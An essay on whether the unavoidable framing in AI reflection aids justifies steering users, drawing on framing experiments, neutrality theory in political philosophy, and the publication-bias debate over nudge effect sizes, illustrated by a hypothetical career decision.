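# Unavoidable framing in AI that helps people reflect, and whether it justifies steering them

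## What does it mean for a reflection aid to frame a decision?

A reflection aid is a tool that helps a person think through a decision or a value without making the decision for them. A sheet of paper ruled into pros and cons would qualify, but the tool is now usually an AI system, often a general chatbot that someone has asked about a personal problem. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people were seeking personal guidance in roughly 6% of a random sample of one million Claude conversations, and that 26% of those conversations concerned work and careers. Many of these users presumably wanted an answer more than a thinking partner. But AI companies want their products to avoid answering some questions directly. Under the policy in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), ChatGPT should not tell a user whether to break up with a boyfriend,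 and should ask questions and weigh pros and cons instead.

People may need help reflecting more than they realise. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) had 40 people write about a big life decision, such as whether to work part-time, to a chat agent that did little more than introduce the topic and ask for detail. The researchers coded the texts for seven kinds of thought, including feelings, experience and other people's perspectives. The average participant touched on 3.2 of the seven and nobody covered them all, yet participants rated the breadth of their own thinking at 3.9 out of 5. The sample is small, and covering more kinds of thought does not obviously mean deciding better. But any aid meant to widen people's thinking has to choose what to bring up, when, and in what words. Those choices make up a frame, meaning the wording, order, emphasis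 or starting point used to present a decision to the person making it.

### Ruth and the bicycle shop

Suppose that Ruth, who earns £48,000 a year at a freight company, asks an AI to help her decide whether to leave and open a bicycle repair shop. She expects to make about £28,000 in the first year. Her savings would cover fourteen months of household costs, and she has a waiting list for the repairs she does at weekends. Her employer pays into her pension and has twice rehired people who left. Of every 100 comparable businesses, 60 still trade after five years and 40 have closed. (Ruth and her figures are inventions for illustration, the survival rate included.)

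Even an AI with no preference about what Ruth does has to make at least seven choices before the conversation ends.

A reflection aid has to ask some question first, and that question can shape the conversation that follows. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested an aid on 128 people facing big decisions, such as quitting a job or starting a business. The aid's scripted questions ranged from what the user's heart wants to what outside constraints stand in the way. Ruth could answer either question honestly, but each would lead to a different conversation. Half the participants talked to a comparison agent instructed to help them use "head, heart, and gut" and to keep its questions "neutral, non-leading". Its users still shifted towards analytical vocabulary, whichever of three styles of reflection they had started from. The other agent tracked the kinds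 of thought each user had voiced and asked about the neglected ones, and its users showed no significant shift of this kind. The researchers only counted words and didn't ask anyone to make a decision, so we don't know whether either agent would affect what people choose.

A reflection aid also frames a decision through the order in which it raises considerations. In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) paused a similar agent whenever it was about to change the subject and asked the user where to go next. Over 232 such moments with 62 users, people picked the agent's intended direction 45.3% of the time, so without the pause the agent would have gone somewhere other than where the user wanted more than half the time. In one set of 19 moments that looked alike to the agent, users gave eight different kinds of reason for having dwelt on a topic, from enjoying talk about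 feelings to having no idea why.

Calling an outcome better or worse also requires a reference point, the state from which gains and losses are measured. The AI can describe Ruth's first year as an income of £28,000 or as a loss of £20,000. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, report that credit-card industry representatives asked for any price difference between cash and card to be called a cash discount, not a card surcharge. Customers give up a discount more readily than they accept a surcharge, though the two prices are the same. Similarly, the AI can state the odds by citing the 60 businesses that still trade or the 40 that have closed.

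An AI also frames a decision by what it leaves out. People often arrive having narrowed a decision to two options, and an AI can accept those two or suggest others. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a research note that describes its conclusions as very tentative, includes a model reply to a product manager at a bank who feels an itch to leave and "maybe start my own thing". The reply adds a younger company, part-time consulting and a move into a neighbouring field, but leaves out a different role at the same bank. It also asks what is behind the itch, and mentions a wish for more meaningful work as one possibility. Under the note's draft guidelines, an AI that raises a consideration the user did not ask about should do so openly, as a separate point.

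The last two choices are the summary and the suggested next step. The summary may be the only part that Ruth rereads or shows to her partner. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) discuss tools that condense the reflections of whole groups. They treat the ability of language models to summarise such material faithfully as an assumption still to explore. They also describe the design choices in these tools as "both necessary and consequential", which applies equally to a conversation with one person. An AI could sensibly suggest that Ruth look at premises or draw up a budget next, but only looking at premises brings her closer to signing a lease.

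Here are two versions of the conversation, compared by the choice the AI makes at each point. Both versions contain only true statements.

| Point of choice | Version that leans towards the shop | Version that leans towards the job |
|---|---|---|
| First question | What would you regret never having tried? | What would you be giving up? |
| Order | The waiting list, then the savings | The savings, then the waiting list |
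| Reference point | The shop would earn you about £28,000 in its first year. | Your income would fall by about £20,000 in the first year. |
| Wording of odds | Of 100 comparable businesses, 60 still trade after five years. | Of 100 comparable businesses, 40 have closed after five years. |
| Left out | The employer's pension contributions | The two people whom the employer rehired |
| Summary | You have customers waiting, more than a year of savings, and better than even odds. | You would take a large pay cut with little over a year of savings, and two in five such businesses close. |
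| Next step | View a vacant unit on Saturday. | Write a twelve-month household budget first. |

Neither column contains a factual error. Ruth sees only one of them, and she can't tell from it that the other was possible. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was normal for people facing a decision. People have a definite preference, might have had a different one under another frame, and are usually unaware of the other frames.

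### The disease problem

Research on framing effects grew from two questions in that 1981 article. Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain rescue. A second group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the gamble. The programmes are the same in both questions, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die.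 Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation comes from prospect theory, their own account of how people choose under risk. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The square root has that shape and can serve as a stand-in for the real curve:

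- Counted as lives saved, the certain option is worth √200, or about 14.1. The gamble is worth one third of √600, or about 8.2, so certainty wins.
- Counted as deaths, the certain option costs √400, which is 20. The gamble costs two thirds of √600, or about 16.3, so the gamble hurts less.

The reversal requires only a curve that flattens in both directions and a wording that moves the zero point. The full theory also gives losses more weight than equal gains and replaces probabilities with "decision weights".

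Tversky and Kahneman wrote that it is not obvious which preference a person should abandon in the disease problem. In some of their other problems, one frame was clearly better once people saw both.

### What counts as a frame

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" for a person's own conception of the acts, outcomes and probabilities involved in a choice, which depends partly on wording and partly on the person's norms and habits. Druckman (2001) collects several other definitions, including one by the sociologist Todd Gitlin on which frames are principles of "selection, emphasis, and presentation". Here, a frame is part of the presentation, because that is the part a designer controls. Ruth may still hear that 40 of 100 businesses have closed and think of it as 60 surviving. A false figure does not count as a frame in this sense, so if the AI told her that 90 of 100 such businesses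 survive, it would be misinforming her, whatever wording it chose.

Equivalence framing means describing the same facts in logically equivalent ways. For example, "60 of the 100 businesses still trade" is equivalent to "40 have closed", and "200 of the 600 people will be saved" is equivalent to "400 will die". "40 have failed" is not equivalent to "40 have closed", because some owners close a sound business to retire. "Most still trade" is not equivalent to "60 still trade", because it would also be true if 51 or 95 did.

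Emphasis framing brings some true considerations forward and leaves others in the background. The question about regret and the question about what Ruth would give up are both fair, and neither is a rewording of the other. *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, which deals with political communication, notes that equivalence frames fit almost any topic, because almost any topic involves quantities that someone can restate, whereas emphasis frames depend on the particular case. Most of the examples in the table above are emphasis frames. Deception by omission is closely related. If the AI mentioned the two rehired colleagues while knowing that the employer had since stopped rehiring, every word would be true, but Ruth would come away with a false belief about her safety net.

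### From defaults to steering

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. If Ruth closes her laptop and never returns to the subject, she stays at the freight company, so staying is the default. An AI agent with access to her email could make resigning the default by scheduling a resignation letter to go out on Friday unless she cancels it. A finished letter in her drafts folder would make resigning easier without changing the default, since she would still have to send it. Conversations have small defaults too. When a reflection aid changes the subject, the conversation moves to the new subject unless the user objects.

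The remaining terms describe who arranged the situation and why. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, separate several that other writers do not distinguish. A choice environment is the set of circumstances in which someone chooses, whether or not anyone designed them. For Ruth, it includes the AI's first question, the hour of the night and the bad day she has just had at work. It does not include the rent on the shop, because a lower rent would improve one of her options without changing the setting in which she compares them.

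Choice architecture is a choice environment arranged by someone who knows how the arrangement is likely to affect choices. The standard example is a school cafeteria, which Ivanković and Moles take from *Nudge* (2008) by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Carolyn, who runs the food service, knows that pupils tend to take what they see first. She could lay out the food to raise profits, to improve the pupils' diet by her standards or theirs, or at random. A start-up that told its chatbot to "help people think" but never checked how the chatbot's opening questions affected people would have created a choice environment, possibly a powerful one, but not choice architecture. Sunstein uses the term more loosely. In McKinsey's interview *Much anew about ‘nudging’*, he says that any situation in which someone makes a choice has an architecture. By that definition,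 choice architecture is unavoidable, even when nobody knows how the arrangement affects choices.

A nudge is choice architecture meant to change behaviour predictably while leaving every option open and easy to take. An AI would be nudging if it opened every conversation about resigning with a question about savings, in order to slow down people who were quitting in anger, provided that Ruth could easily skip the question. If it refused to discuss leases until she had finished a six-week budgeting course, it would be doing more than nudging, because she could still open her shop but no longer easily. The same would be true of Carolyn if she moved the desserts to another building. Thaler and Sunstein also required a nudge to make people better off by their own standards. Without this condition, a nudge can serve someone other than the person nudged. Many later writers drop it, as Ivanković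 and Moles note, and Sunstein too now counts measures that protect third parties, such as automatic enrolment in clean-energy plans in Switzerland.

Steering means choosing a frame because it makes people more likely to reach the outcome the designer prefers. A bank that sells business loans would be steering if it set its assistant to quote the 60 survivors because more users then applied. A designer who chose the same figure because test users read positive sentences faster would not be steering by this definition, even if just as many people became self-employed as a result. It is harder to say whether having a different reason excuses a designer who knew about the effect all along.

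### The inevitability argument

The designer of Ruth's AI has to choose some version of the conversation, and may well think that one of them would do her more good. Thaler and Sunstein responded to the same situation in the cafeteria with the inevitability argument, which Ivanković and Moles call possibly the most important argument for the permissibility of choice architecture. The argument is that some influence on choice is unavoidable, because people face every decision in some wording, order and setting, and that it is therefore permissible to arrange that influence deliberately. If the argument succeeds, the designer may pick a column of the table for Ruth's benefit, and she cannot complain merely that someone picked.

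## Is there a neutral way to present a decision?

The inevitability argument assumes that some influence on choice is unavoidable. Sunstein states a strong version of this premise in *The Ethics of Nudging* (Verfassungsblog, 2015). He writes that nudges and choice architecture are both inevitable, that it is "pointless to wish them away", and that a government nudges even when it does not want to. People often express the same idea by saying that no presentation is neutral. That claim can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of support.

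The claim that no presentation of a decision is neutral can mean that every presentation has some form. Ruth's AI has to open with some question and mention one consideration before another. This is trivially true, but the form may or may not affect what she does.

It can also mean that for every decision, some change of form would shift what people choose. That is an empirical claim, and it is false for some decisions, setting aside tricks such as hiding an option in tiny print. Someone with a severe peanut allergy will choose tomato soup over satay whichever the menu lists first. A person who would make the same choice under every frame in a comparison is a consistent chooser, and for some decisions almost everyone is one. Ruth's options are much more evenly matched. Defenders of nudging only need form to matter in decisions like hers.

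Or it can mean that no form is neutral by every standard. Suppose the AI has found six considerations about the shop and three about the job. If it gives the two options equal space, each consideration about the job gets twice as much room as each one about the shop. If it gives every consideration equal space, the shop gets twice as much room as the job. Experiments can't settle this, because the conflict between the two standards follows from arithmetic. But a presentation could fail some standards and still meet the one that matters, so we need to know which standards there are.

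### Effect, aim and justification

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Their distinctions carry over to a designer fairly well if we replace ways of life with options. The political theorist Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, defines several standards, three of which look like this once adapted:

- **Neutrality of effect:** the presentation makes no option more likely to be chosen than it would otherwise have been.
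- **Neutrality of aim:** the designer did not select the presentation in order to favour any option.
- **Neutrality of justification:** the designer's basic reason for selecting it does not rest on a judgement that one option is more valuable.

The liberal philosopher John Rawls wrote in 1993 that neutrality may mean that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one view of life over another, which is neutrality of aim. Kniess (2024) takes the same side in *Shaping people's preferences*, in a discussion of tobacco policy. He thinks neutrality of effect "seems a hopeless ideal" but still expects governments to be neutral in their aims and justifications.

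Joseph Raz, a critic of liberal neutrality, set a more demanding test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), and *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) defends it. On Raz's main definition, you are neutral only if you could affect how the parties fare, you help or hinder them equally, and you do so because the effect is equal. If the effects are equal by accident, Raz calls it "by-product neutrality".

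A design can have a neutral aim without a neutral justification, and vice versa. A bank that profits from business loans might steer users towards opening shops without believing that self-employment is a better life. Its design satisfies neutrality of justification but not neutrality of aim. A designer who finds salaried work dull might choose the question about regret because it reflects what she thinks matters in life, with no wish to change anyone's choice. Her aim is neutral, but her justification is not. Neutrality of aim seems the more useful standard for a reflection aid, since neutrality of justification would permit the bank's steering and so miss most of what Ruth would object to.

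### The missing baseline

Judging whether a presentation is neutral in its effect requires comparing what people choose with what they would "otherwise" have chosen. If "otherwise" means with no frame at all, there may be no such choice, because Ruth can't think about leaving her job without some words, some order and some starting point. Framing experiments don't supply this baseline either. The disease problem compares two wordings, and no third group could read the story without any wording, so the experiment can't show which group's choices the wording shifted, or whether it shifted both.

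Designers can use a substitute baseline, but the result depends on which one they choose. In a hypothetical group of 100 people in Ruth's position, 40 would resign if they never spoke to an AI, 30 would resign after seeing a good careers adviser, and 35 would resign after using the reflection aid. The aid therefore discourages resignation compared with no AI but encourages it compared with the adviser.

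Raz thought this problem was general, because there are always different baselines that lead to conflicting judgements and no rational grounds for preferring one. His example was Uruguay, which had no relations with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose Uruguay could have sold both countries a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start supplying the country with the shortage to stay neutral. On the ordinary understanding, starting to supply one side during a war would have ended its neutrality.

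The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the answer depends on the warring countries' rational expectations. If neither was counting on Uruguay, Uruguay hinders nobody by staying out. Iwasa answers that expectations can vary even in the same circumstances, depending on what each party assumes. That seems right for AI too, because Ruth might reasonably expect it to be an adviser, a reference book or something like a friend.

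Raz's "no rational grounds" is probably too strong here. A company that wants to know whether its product makes people resign has a good reason to compare users with similar people who didn't use it. But the company can't conclude that the second group's choices were free of influence. Kniess points out that people form their preferences among norms, laws and institutions that already favour some preferences over others. The 40 people who would resign without the AI have heard their families' opinions and seen advertisements for business loans.

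Even with an agreed baseline, neutrality of effect would rule out too much. Patten notes that legal protection for basic liberties makes unpopular ways of life harder to sustain than if the law forced people to stay in them, and liberals don't think they owe anyone compensation for that. Similarly, some users will change their minds when an aid gives them the correct survival rate for small businesses, but it would be strange to call the aid biased for that reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside, though the philosopher Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly.

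A designer's aim can be neutral even if there is no baseline for what people would have decided without the AI's framing. Suppose a designer has the AI begin with whatever topic the user raised first, because this makes conversations easier to follow. People who are fed up with their jobs tend to raise their boss first, and perhaps more of them resign as a result. We may never know how many would have resigned otherwise, but we can still ask why the designer chose the rule, and it wasn't to get people to resign.

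The weakness of this standard is that it counts too much as neutral. Patten's example is a legislature that gives the majority religion official status to strengthen the state's authority, without any view on whether the religion is true. A test of intentions may count this as neutral, though most people would not. Similarly, a designer who drops Ruth's pension from the summary to save space passes the test, even though the summary she gets is lopsided.

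### Five supposedly neutral presentations

The AI could tell Ruth only that this is a personal decision. Raz borrowed a case from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two children ask their father to take sides in a dispute. If he refuses, the older and stronger child wins. Raz concluded that the father can be neutral and still be unfair to the younger child. Refusing to answer Ruth similarly favors staying in her job, because staying is the default. Refusing also differs from being absent, because she has asked for help and may take the refusal as a warning.

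One option is to ask only open questions. "What matters most to you here?" leaves more up to Ruth than "What would you be giving up?", but it also leaves in place whatever frame she arrived with, including the influence of her bad day at work. Users of Tarvirdians and colleagues' comparison agent still drifted towards analytical vocabulary, even though its questions sounded neutral. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) favours AI that uses open-ended Socratic inquiry over AI that nudges. That may well be an improvement, but somebody still has to decide which questions the AI asks.

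Koralus discusses an employer who can enrol people in a pension plan unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make them choose before they can proceed. Forcing a choice removes the default, but it is arguably coercive, as Koralus says, because employees can't do anything else until they have dealt with the form. The form's wording can also affect what they choose. People choose differently on average when asked which option to reject than when asked which to accept, and a form that asks both questions may still favour one answer through their order.

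Ruth's case adds a difficulty, because waiting is one of her real options. If the AI offers only "resign" and "stay", it pushes her to decide now, when she might sensibly wait six months. Adding "not yet" lets her pick it every month and remain at the freight company for a decade, which makes staying the default again.

The AI can word a decision symmetrically by saying both that 60 businesses still trade and that 40 have closed, and by giving each option a paragraph of the same length. This is close to Patten's preferred standard, which he calls neutrality of treatment and which requires equal inputs rather than equal results. Under this standard, a philanthropist who gives two projects the same sum treats them equally, even if one needs more money to succeed.

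Patten also shows that equal treatment can have very unequal effects. In his example, a town lets any group book a field for a team sport. Many residents want softball and a handful want cricket, so the softball players get their games and the cricketers never find enough people for a match. Similarly, a paragraph about pension contributions and one about a queue of customers might be the same length, yet one might sway the reader much more than the other. The designer also has to put one paragraph first and decide what should be equal, which brings back the problem of the six considerations and the three.

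A designer who leaves an AI's opening question unchanged to avoid meddling still has to justify that choice. Kniess makes this argument about government, in reply to the view that it should set minimal rules and let preferences develop on their own. He says there is "no natural default", so leaving things alone needs justifying like any other choice. He adds that a government that stands back leaves people exposed to influence from others, such as tobacco companies that advertise on billboards and place their products in films. An opening question kept from an earlier version of a chatbot has no special claim to neutrality either, since it may have been chosen without regard to its effects, or someone in sales may have chosen it because of them.

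None of the five presentations guarantees neutrality of effect. All of them can satisfy neutrality of aim, but none guarantees that either, because a designer can choose any of them to steer someone toward a particular decision. For example, a company that wanted Ruth to stay in her job could have its AI say nothing.

### When different frames give the same result

These failures matter only where the choice of frame changes the outcome, and Koralus thinks people exaggerate how often it does. Framing effects are systematic, he writes, but objectively equivalent rewording can't change every choice, and researchers have to work hard to find a frame that makes a significant difference. Some effects also shrink with practice. For example, the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it, is weaker among people with trading experience. Koralus argues that for many choices,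 a large class of equivalent frames will yield roughly the same results on average, and that in those cases it is wrong to call framing effects inevitable. How many choices are like this depends partly on how large framing effects are after correcting for publication bias.

Koralus accepts that some defaults have to stay, because people don't have the attention to make an active choice about everything. But he denies that this makes choice architecture inevitable. Many old cities grew gradually, as people built in response to one constraint after another. Koralus doesn't see what anyone would gain from calling the result urban planning and then saying that urban planning is inevitable wherever people live in cities. Sunstein uses "choice architecture" more loosely, so that it covers even a sunny day or a full moon, which nobody chose in order to influence a decision. This makes his claim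 true but much weaker.

One reason for caution about applying Koralus's point to reflection aids is that it concerns equivalent frames, while most of the choices Ruth's AI makes are about emphasis. Asking about her savings brings different facts to mind than asking about her regrets. Rewordings often have equal effects, but we can't assume that such questions do.

Equal averages can also hide many changes in individual decisions. Suppose that 40 of 100 users resign when the AI asks about regret first, and 40 also resign when it starts with a different question. The question about regret might have persuaded ten people to resign who would otherwise have stayed, and ten to stay who would otherwise have resigned. The choice of question would then have changed what twenty people did without changing the total. A designer could truthfully report no average difference between the questions, and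 Ruth could still be one of the twenty.

### Approximating neutrality

Some AI researchers accept that a system cannot be fully neutral and ask how close it can get. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) do this for political topics in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They argue that neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility, that a moderate position is still a position, and that doing nothing favours the stronger side. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, they say, because consequences are uncertain and a decision-maker's true intent is hidden. They also argue that training data and human raters introduce bias, and that because language models are probabilistic, a model that is neutral on average can still lean one way in a particular reply.

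Together, these points make a good case that no system is neutral by every standard, but they are weaker against neutrality of aim. A designer's aim may be neutral even if people checking can't discover what it was. Patten also answers the point about values by arguing that people can have partisan reasons for being neutral. For example, the United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Similarly, a company might stay neutral between Ruth's options because it values her independence, even though some people reject that value. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance.

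They propose eight techniques, which apply to a single reply (output), one AI's behaviour across many conversations (system), or all the AIs in use (ecosystem). They rate each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints, and user agency (users' control over what information they get).

| Technique | Level | Formal definition | In words | Rated as lacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
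| Refusal | Output | M(x) = ∅ | The reply has no content. | Utility, agency |
| Avoidance | Output | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | The reply stays at least a distance k in meaning from a direct answer y*. | Clarity, agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | Output | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The reply contains all m reasonable viewpoints. | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Output | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | A reply with bias i comes with a description of that bias. | Safety, fairness |
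| Uniform neutrality | System | M(x\|K) ≈ M(x\|L) | Replies stay about the same when details of the user or topic change from K to L. | Agency |
| Reflective neutrality | System | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | Each user gets a system that shares their bias. | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | System | Mᵢ, B(i) | A system with bias i comes with a description of that bias. | Safety, fairness |
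| Neutrality through diversity | Ecosystem | Var(M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)) > k | The replies of n different systems vary by more than a threshold k. | Safety, clarity |

No technique meets all five criteria. Refusal is easy to understand, but it frustrates users and could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Avoidance can favour a side by accident. For example, if someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the AI says the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement. Pluralism depends on a disputed idea of which viewpoints are reasonable, and it can make weak views look as credible as strong ones. Disclosure leaves the bias in place, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that biased models still influence people who know about the bias.

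The definitions are also easier to satisfy than their names suggest. An AI that told every user to resign would have perfect uniform neutrality. If Ruth arrived fed up with her employer, an AI with reflective neutrality would echo her low opinion of it. The formulas measure whether replies are distant, complete, consistent, varied or honestly labelled. Because they don't measure what users go on to choose, they are a poor test of neutrality of effect, but they also need no baseline.

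This helps with a disagreement about Raz. Fisher and colleagues take their idea of approximation from his remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa reads the same book as arguing that a state can't even approximate neutrality, and adds an argument of his own. Suppose two citizens want different amounts of some good, −4 and 6 on a numerical scale. The state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen arrives who wants exactly 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state could get closer to neutrality, Iwasa says, by supplying 1,000, which is a long way from what everyone wants and therefore useless to them all. (The three distances do become nearly equal in proportion, but the gap between the largest and the smallest grows from 5 to 10.)

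Refusal is a bit like supplying 1,000, because it treats the viewpoints alike by giving the user nothing on any of them. But Iwasa's argument concerns equal distance from what people want, and an AI can meet other standards to varying degrees. It can cover four of five reasonable viewpoints or two of them, and it can treat users more or less consistently. If there is no baseline, though, a designer can't claim that covering more viewpoints brings people's choices closer to what they would have been without influence.

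Fisher and colleagues also tested how ten models from 2024 and early 2025, now several generations old, answered political questions. They chose in advance which technique suited each type of question. For 150 questions of political opinion, they wanted the models to present several viewpoints. GPT-4o did this in 99.3% of its replies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98%, Llama 3.3 in 92% and DeepSeek's R1 in 69%. R1 took a side without saying so in 21% of its replies.

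The results were different for 48 questions about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 65% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8%, mostly because Claude presented several viewpoints instead. GPT-4o labelled the replies, including its own. Two people checked a sample and agreed with its labels 75% of the time overall but only half the time on the rights questions, so the figures for rights are not very reliable. Agreement was higher on political opinion, at 84%, but those labels record only which technique a reply used. If an AI gave Ruth the case for the shop in four warm paragraphs and the case for her job in one dry sentence, a labeller could still mark the reply as pluralist.

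## How large are framing and default effects after correction for publication bias?

Koralus thinks researchers have to work hard to find a frame that makes a significant difference. Hundreds of published experiments seem to contradict him, but if researchers mostly publish experiments in which the frame had an effect, the journals would be full of framing effects even if he were right. Any estimate of how much the AI's wording could affect Ruth's decision has to account for the unpublished experiments.

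### How unpublished results inflate an average

Framing experiments measure different things, from pension contributions to helpings of pasta, so researchers usually convert the results to a common scale, such as Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. Suppose users rate, from 0 to 100, how ready they are to resign, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 20. If the average is 58 in the group asked about regret and 50 in the group asked what they would give up, d is 8 divided by 20, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

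For yes-or-no choices, one common way to calculate d is to compute 2 arcsin √p for each group, where p is the share of people who chose the option, and take the difference. If 40 of 100 users resign under one frame and 60 of 100 under another, d is again about 0.4. As a rough rule, each 0.1 of d corresponds to a difference of about five people in a hundred, as long as neither option is very unpopular.

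A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average. That average will be too high if striking results are published more often than null or contrary ones, which is called publication bias. Suppose ten teams each test two versions of the same opening question, with 50 people per version, and the true effect is 0.10. By chance, their estimates differ: −0.20, −0.10, −0.05, 0.00, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.40. These average 0.10, the true effect. But only the two results of 0.40 are statistically significant, and if journals publish only those, the published average is 0.40, four times the true effect.

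A selection model is meant to correct for this by estimating how likely each kind of result was to be published. Suppose the journals publish both significant results and half of the others (−0.10, 0.00, 0.10 and 0.25). The published average is now 0.175. If the model correctly estimates that half of the non-significant results are missing, it in effect counts each of those four twice, and the average falls to 0.13. This estimate is difficult to make because the model has only the published results to work from.

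Other methods compare small studies with large ones. A small study needs a large effect to reach significance, so publication bias inflates the average effect more among small published studies than among large ones. The precision effect test (PET) fits a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, then uses the line to estimate the effect at a standard error of zero, where there is no chance error. If studies with a standard error of 0.2 average 0.40, and studies with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.20, the estimated effect is zero. That estimate would be too low if the small studies had larger effects for some other reason, such as a more intensive intervention.

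Effects can differ between studies for reasons other than chance, which statisticians call heterogeneity. If a question about savings makes people with money more likely to resign and people in debt less likely to, the average effect might be zero even though the question affects almost everyone.

### The dispute over nudging

*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average d of 0.43. If 40 of 100 people would otherwise resign, an effect of that size would raise the number to about 61. The paper also found signs of publication bias, and calculated that the average would be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but its main conclusions rest on the uncorrected figure.

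*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data using robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which combines many selection and small-study models, giving the most weight to those that predict the data best. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 with only the most precise estimate from each study. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

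| Method | Main assumption | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (Mertens and colleagues) | The published studies are a fair sample. | 0.43 |
| Selection model (Szaszi and colleagues) | The chance of publication depends on the result, and true effects follow a bell curve. | −0.01 |
| Adequately powered studies only (Szaszi and colleagues) | Studies large enough to detect the effect are the ones to trust. | 0.07 |
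| Trim and fill (Szaszi and colleagues) | Without bias, results would lie symmetrically around the average, so any gap on one side shows missing studies. | 0.08 |
| RoBMA (Maier and colleagues) | The truth lies close to some mixture of the selection and small-study models. | 0.04 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' paper is easy to misread. Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.95 for nudges overall, so the data were about equally likely whether the average effect was zero or not. For nudges that provide information, the data were about 34 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it was not. They also found that effects varied within almost every category, so some nudges might work well even where the average effect is zero.

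In the Data Colada blog post *Meaningless Means #1*, the behavioural scientists Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) argue that both the original average and the corrected ones are meaningless. They looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two categories. The largest effect on food choices, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where people ate more pasta on days when it served bigger portions. The researcher who ran that study told them it had not involved a nudge. The smallest effect on food choices, a d of −0.24, came from an online experiment that moved the vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu. The average of the two is 1.42, which wouldn't help anyone plan a menu or choose a portion size.

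They also doubt the corrections. With RoBMA, the estimated average effect of financial nudges was zero, with no evidence of heterogeneity. Taken literally, this means that neither making one kind of car insurance the default nor reminding borrowers that they signed an honour code has any effect. Publication bias can also make the average effect look too small, because researchers may not bother to test nudges whose effects are large and obvious.

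Maier and colleagues replied in *Rejoinder*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles. They agreed that such different nudges ideally shouldn't be pooled, but said they had to use the same studies to test the original conclusion. They also defended averages as a check on small studies, whose results could easily be luck. For example, a study of bedtime text messages found a d of 1.18 among 20 white teenagers, but Maier and colleagues' estimate after taking the other reminder studies into account is 0.07. They calculate that only 21.5% of the nudges in the academic literature have a true effect above 0.3. With hindsight, they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title.

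The reply works best when the interventions are similar. Other studies of reminders can help us judge whether a result from 20 teenagers was a fluke. It is less clear how much they help us estimate the effect of a default, and a designer choosing Ruth's first question would learn little from an average that includes studies of pasta.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes a different objection in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). He points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. If the true effects followed a bell curve with Maier and colleagues' average of 0.04 and standard deviation of about 0.32, around 45% of nudges would backfire. The models attribute the shortage of negative results to researchers not publishing them. Schimmack's alternative is that most nudges have a slight effect in the intended direction and a few have a large one. Either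 account would produce many small positive results, a few large ones and hardly any negative ones, so we can't tell from the published estimates which is right, and the near-zero average depends on assuming a symmetric curve.

Schimmack then calculates the average of only the true effects that are positive, which is 0.26 under the RoBMA model and 0.44 under the selection model. His own method, which uses only positive results and doesn't assume a bell curve, gives 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60).

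These figures are less encouraging for a nudger than they look. Even if effects vary around zero, averaging only the positive ones gives a positive number. A designer who can't tell in advance whether a question will encourage or discourage resignation should expect the average of all the effects, both positive and negative. But Schimmack's point still matters a great deal for Ruth, because a near-zero average across many frames can hide changed decisions, just as equal averages for two questions can.

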